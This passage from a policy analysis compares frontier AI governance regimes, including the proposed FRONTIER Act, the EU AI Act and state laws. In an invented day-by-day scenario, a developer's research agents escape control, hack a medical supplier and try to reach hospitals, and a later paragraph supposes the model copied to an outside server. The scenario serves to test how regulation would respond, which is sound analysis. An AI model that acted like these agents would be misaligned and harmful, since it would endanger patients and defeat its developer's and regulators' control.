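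If all the bodies used the same file of evidence, a flaw in that file could make every layer fail together, although sharing it would save money and time. The best compromise is probably for the bodies to share raw material, such as access to the model and its training records, but choose their own tests and draw their own conclusions. A developer that falsified the records could still mislead all of them, so at least one body should collect some evidence itself.

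Having many bodies involved also makes it harder to say who was responsible for a mistake. The verifier can say the decision belonged to the regulator, and the regulator can say the verifier raised no alarm. A law can reduce this problem by naming one body that must decide about each type of danger, while letting the others object in public. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal design for keeping AI systems within the law that would record every verdict and decision, and who made it. These records would help a court or an inquiry find out who knew about a danger and when.

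The hardest objection is that one excellent agency might be better than several mediocre ones. In the example above, three layers with a shared weakness miss 13% of dangers. A single agency that missed only 10% would do better, act faster and be easier to hold responsible. But nobody knows how to build an agency that good for frontier AI, or how to tell in advance whether one is. And if that agency were captured, there would be no other layer to catch its mistakes.

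A government can build the layers in stages. Gunningham and Sinclair suggest holding some instruments in reserve and announcing which failures would bring them into use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would also add its layers in sequence, leaving the technically hardest checks for a later treaty among many countries. For frontier AI, a reasonable start would be registration of large training runs, one assigned verifier for each developer, a public authority with emergency powers, and courts that remain open to everyone. Planted problems could then show which dangers all these layers miss, and the next layer should catch those.

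## Judging the regimes now in force or proposed

No government has yet set up the starting regime described above. The FRONTIER Act, a bill still in committee, comes closest on paper, and its text is detailed enough to assess.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill sorts developers first by training compute and then by money, adding up the previous 36 months and including affiliates.

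| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP) | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
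| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO |

A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI in three years but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO. A June 2026 discussion draft seems to have been broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislature, that draft would have made "large" developers hire a licensed IVO.

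The yearly auditor would check only compliance, while the IVO would assess adequacy. A middle-tier company would therefore never face an adequacy assessment, although the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for its framework.

Registration would require a large developer to give the government its addresses, contacts and main owners, which for a private company means anyone with at least a 5% stake. The developer would not have to announce a training run. The bill also doesn't give the Under Secretary chip or cloud records, so a developer that understated its training compute might never appear on the list.

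### The bill's test of acceptable risk

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each of them is. In simplified form:

B > p × H

B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is instead one in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement.

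The test has a sensible purpose. The ability to find security flaws makes a model both dangerous and useful, and a fixed limit on danger could stop defenders from using such a model. But the benefits may go to the developer and its customers while other people bear the risk, and the formula gives a dollar of profit the same weight as a dollar of damage. In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, an elected government would decide how much risk is acceptable. Here Congress would set a principle, and private verifiers would work out most of what it means, using methods that the Under Secretary approves.

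The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count, so the bill would not cover the military use that worries Buterin.

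The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to approve a release, and a developer may publish its safety report on the same day as the model. Amodei wants a stricter system. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards.

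### How the bill would control verifiers

Each very large developer would choose its own IVO, which brings back the conflict of interest that Weil described. To limit this conflict, the bill requires an applicant to show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a licence. A licensed IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first, and the IVO has to describe any limits on its access. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check a finding, which makes a lenient report more likely to be discovered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs are independent.

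The rule for revoking licences is especially well designed because it protects IVOs that report strictly. If a model that an IVO has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, the IVO loses its licence unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

The rule on lawsuits works in the opposite direction. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because one claim could bankrupt them. But this protection also covers carelessness, so a careless verifier would have little to lose except its licence.

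IVOs might also start work late. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. Existing companies would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one able to take on the work. If that happened at the end of 2027, they would have until the end of 2028. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so an administration that disliked the scheme could delay issuing one indefinitely.

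### An invented incident, day by day

Suppose the whole Act is in force and Larch, a very large developer, uses its newest model as a team of research agents inside the company.

- Day 1: Monitoring software records strange traffic leaving a test network. Engineers suspect a configuration error, and no legal deadline begins.
- Day 10: An engineer discovers that the agents have broken into a medical supplier's computers and are trying to reach the hospitals it serves. Larch now has good reason to believe it has lost control of the model, so it has 72 hours to report this. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.
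- Day 13: Larch reports to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who have opted in receive the report too. The Under Secretary orders an extra assessment.
- Day 17: The IVO decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce and seven days to send a fuller report.
- Day 20: The referral reaches the Secretary.
- Day 21: The Secretary issues a provisional order that forbids Larch to run the model outside a sealed environment. The order takes effect when Larch receives it, and Congress gets a copy within three days.
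- Day 31: Larch asks for a hearing on the last day it can.
- Day 61: The Secretary has to decide the case by today.
- Day 66: The provisional order lapses after 45 days unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

In this story, the government stops the model 11 days after Larch understands the problem. The two reports account for six of those days. The IVO and the Secretary take the other five to decide, and the bill sets no limit on that time. The Secretary could act sooner, since an order does not require a referral. Larch also has no duty to tell its IVO about the incident directly, so the IVO would have to ask for the records or hear about it from the Under Secretary.

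The first nine days are harder to shorten by law. The deadline starts only when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief", so a company that investigates slowly also reports late. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand their agents' traffic, and a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference until they did.

Most real incidents might never reach day 21. Larch's agents threaten hospitals, so the Secretary could plausibly fear many deaths. If the agents had instead stolen data from a software company, Larch would probably still have to report a loss of control, but an emergency order would require a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

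### Protection for developers

A Secretary who wanted to hurt Larch could also use this power. No court may review a provisional order before the final order, except on constitutional grounds. The hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, before an officer the Secretary may choose. Larch could therefore lose its best model for 45 days without an ordinary appeal, and Amodei considered a six-week delay very substantial in the current race.

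Other clauses limit the damage. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show Larch the evidence and prove that it supports the order. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A federal court in Washington has to expedite any challenge to a final order.

The bill also bars every other federal official, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to a real problem. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Under the bill, a court could cancel a similar action if fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial reason for it. The clause would not have helped Anthropic when the Pentagon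 called the company a supply-chain risk, and officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason for a restriction.

The Secretary of Commerce would issue the emergency orders and also appoint the Under Secretary, who would write the rules and license the IVOs. A president who wanted to protect a favoured company could therefore weaken all three safeguards by pressuring the Secretary, which is the kind of common-cause failure discussed earlier.

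### What the fines amount to

Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that broke one rule for 90 days would owe at most $90 million. That is about 5% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, which takes in about $1.7 billion a year. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $90 million in about 16 hours, and Alphabet, with revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, does so in about two.

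| Rule broken | Maximum for one violation lasting 90 days | Share of $50 billion in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, registration | $900,000 | 0.002% |
| FRONTIER Act, most other duties | $90 million | 0.18% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $900 million | 1.8% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% |

A fine deters a company only if it costs more than obeying. Suppose a new model would increase the $50 billion company's revenue by 10%. Each day of delay would then cost it $13.7 million in sales, more than the daily fine for ignoring even an emergency order. The lost profit would be smaller because running the model also costs money, but this matters little for the ordinary $1 million fine, which is far below the lost sales.

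The company would still face other penalties. Each broken duty counts as a separate violation, and a court can order the company to comply. Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably worry executives more than the fine. The fine for not registering is the hardest to defend, because the regulator uses the register to identify large developers.

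### What the states would lose

The bill's preemption clause would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause targets the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It defends the clause as limited to the functions the federal law would take over.

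States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Part of California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, because a claim that a company misled the public does not depend on an AI-specific law. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue for the federal fines. But if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to pause, even if the federal case was weak.

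The timing could leave a gap. The ban on state duties has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal system for incident reports could take 180 days to appear, and the duty to publish a framework would begin after a year. During that time, California might be unable to enforce its own version of either rule. The word "new" might exempt existing laws, although the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. A clause that left state laws in place until the federal duties began would close the gap.

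The clause is also unclear about small models. It protects developers of any AI model, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. A court would have to decide whether a state could require audits of a dangerous distilled model that the federal law does not cover.

The next table puts the bill through the six jobs.

| Job | Who would do it | Governance model | What is missing |
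|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whom the rules cover | Congress, with an Under Secretary who can only raise the thresholds | Compute, combined with company size | Dangerous models below 10^26 FLOP |
| Keep them covered | Developers register themselves | None, apart from self-reporting | Chip or cloud records |
| Set the safety standard | The Under Secretary, developers and IVOs | Private, under public rules | An agreed way to measure risk |
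| Check it | Auditors and IVOs | Private | Someone other than the developer to choose them |
| Compel correction | The Secretary, courts, and federal and state attorneys general | Public, and partly decentralised | Fines that grow with revenue |
| Cope with models outside anyone's control | Nobody | None | A way to deal with copies |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's binding rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

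The details are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the law. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. They also hire outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still obey the Act, and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

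The most useful feature for a layered regime is the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The panel can do this even for a model below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which gives the regime a second way to bring models under the rules. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. The FRONTIER Act would also have expert panels, but they would advise only on IVO licences.

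Critics in industry think these duties will delay new models in Europe, a worry Google expressed even as it signed the code. Supporters can answer that the biggest developers all kept selling there. A more serious weakness is that the Act mainly covers models that a developer places on the European market, so Larch could use its agents in an American laboratory for months before most of the duties applied. Once the law applied, the code would give Larch five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

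### California's frontier law

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It uses the 10^26 FLOP threshold and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a joint report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but harm may occur while they wait for evidence. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence, which the state can use to write better rules later. One contributor to the report now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, so the group knows the subject well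 but is not detached from it.

The report also finds that California still has to strengthen the evaluation of models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The first task remains because the legislature removed a clause that would have required a yearly outside audit and sent the results to the attorney general. SB 53 therefore relies much more on trust than on verification, since the state can punish a company that breaks its framework but no outsider regularly checks whether it has.

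Audit bills have repeatedly failed in California. Trade groups offered an explanation in a letter about a related bill, which called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", without common standards or rules of professional conduct. The description is fair, but a legislature that waits for a mature industry may wait a long time, because few firms will train auditors before anyone has to hire them.

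### What happened to SB 813

Governor Newsom signed SB 813, California's law on verifiers, on 9 September 2026, after the Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms the signature and says the law takes effect on 1 January. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, although an Assembly committee heard it on 1 July.

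The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law dropped this liability shield. A court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case. The previous section recommended the same treatment for certificates.

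Without the shield, the law gives developers little reason to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, neither of which is mandatory. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs. An IVO's first annual report will come at least a year after the agency designates it. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

The law does begin to build the auditing profession that the trade groups found lacking. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Because SB 813 places no duty on developers, it might survive the FRONTIER Act.

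Fathom sponsored SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier plan for a seven-member commission, arguing that seven people could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance and every other field. The final law replaced the commission with working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The working groups bring in more expertise, but they also give the companies influence over who is qualified to check them.

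### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks, so it has experience with powerful companies that know more than their regulator. The act does not require outside audits.

Illinois's law, SB 315, applies to companies that develop large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each has to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor the necessary records and publish a summary of the findings. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the audit report. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

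The FRONTIER Act's list of what an audit report must contain matches the Illinois list almost item by item. If passed, the Act would copy Illinois's audit requirements and end the state's own, perhaps before anyone knew how well the audits worked. Illinois also requires only a compliance audit, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding'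 Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The accord has no fines, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". These layers are also much less independent than they sound, because each company would run or arrange all of them itself, so a chief executive who dominates the board could weaken every one.

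The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws, so it does not rule out stronger rules. Its most likely benefit is that companies that have publicly promised outside audits will find it harder to oppose a law requiring them. The mixed record of the 2023 promises to the White House is a reason to expect little more.

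### A review process that nobody outside can read

The federal government also reviews some models before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks companies for early access to their models. The voluntary review lasts 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version of the order, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials and leading AI companies had met at the White House and produced a framework for the reviews.

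The administration did not publish its AI framework. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. Details of how officials test a model for hacking ability may need to stay secret, but the criteria for choosing models and the limits on officials' powers do not. Unless officials publish these, a small developer cannot prepare for a review, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally.

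The Center for American Progress argues that the programme is "voluntary" in name only, because the government had already used export controls against Anthropic and could do the same to others. The think tank often opposes the administration, but its argument does not depend on the government's motives. A company that has seen a competitor lose access to the market will find it hard to refuse a government request. The arrangement therefore gives officials much of the power of a licensing system without the written reasons, deadlines and appeals that the FRONTIER Act would require.

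### China's check before release

China relies more on approval before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules give the state a check that the American laws lack, but they focus heavily on political content. They also exclude companies that develop and use a model without offering it to the public, so Larch's internal agents would not be covered here either.

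### The regimes compared

| Regime and status | Decide whom the rules cover | Keep them covered | Set the safety standard | Check it | Compel correction | Cope with models outside anyone's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and spending | Self-registration | Benefits must outweigh risk | Auditors; IVOs for the largest | Fines and emergency orders | No |
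| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP or designation | Self-notification; expert alerts | The Act and a voluntary code | AI Office; some outside evaluators | Fines up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market | No |
| California (SB 53 in force; SB 813 from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue | Self-reporting | Developer's framework | Voluntary IVOs | Fines up to $1 million per violation | No |
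| New York (from January 2027) | Compute, then revenue | Self-reporting | Developer's framework | State office | Fines | No |
| Illinois (enacted) | Large models, then revenue | Self-reporting | Developer's framework | Yearly compliance audit | State enforcement | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | No | Companies' own controls | Auditors the companies choose | No | No |

All of these regimes rely on developers to admit that they are covered. The EU's expert alerts partly remedy this, because they let an outsider start the process. The United States could add another partial remedy fairly cheaply by giving the officials who would oversee frontier safety records of who owns data centres' large customers. Its November 2026 export rule already makes some data centres find this out, but neither that rule nor the FRONTIER Act requires such records to be sent to those officials.

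The most common gap is in the last column. Each law puts its duties on a developer that the government can name, so it can only act on open weights before release. The FRONTIER Act would treat publishing weights as a major change that requires a new report, and the EU applies its systemic-risk duties to open models as well as closed ones, but neither can do much afterwards. If Larch's agents had copied the model to an outside server on day 5, the Secretary's order on day 21 would bind Larch, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them. A stranger who found the copy and ran it independently would not violate the order.
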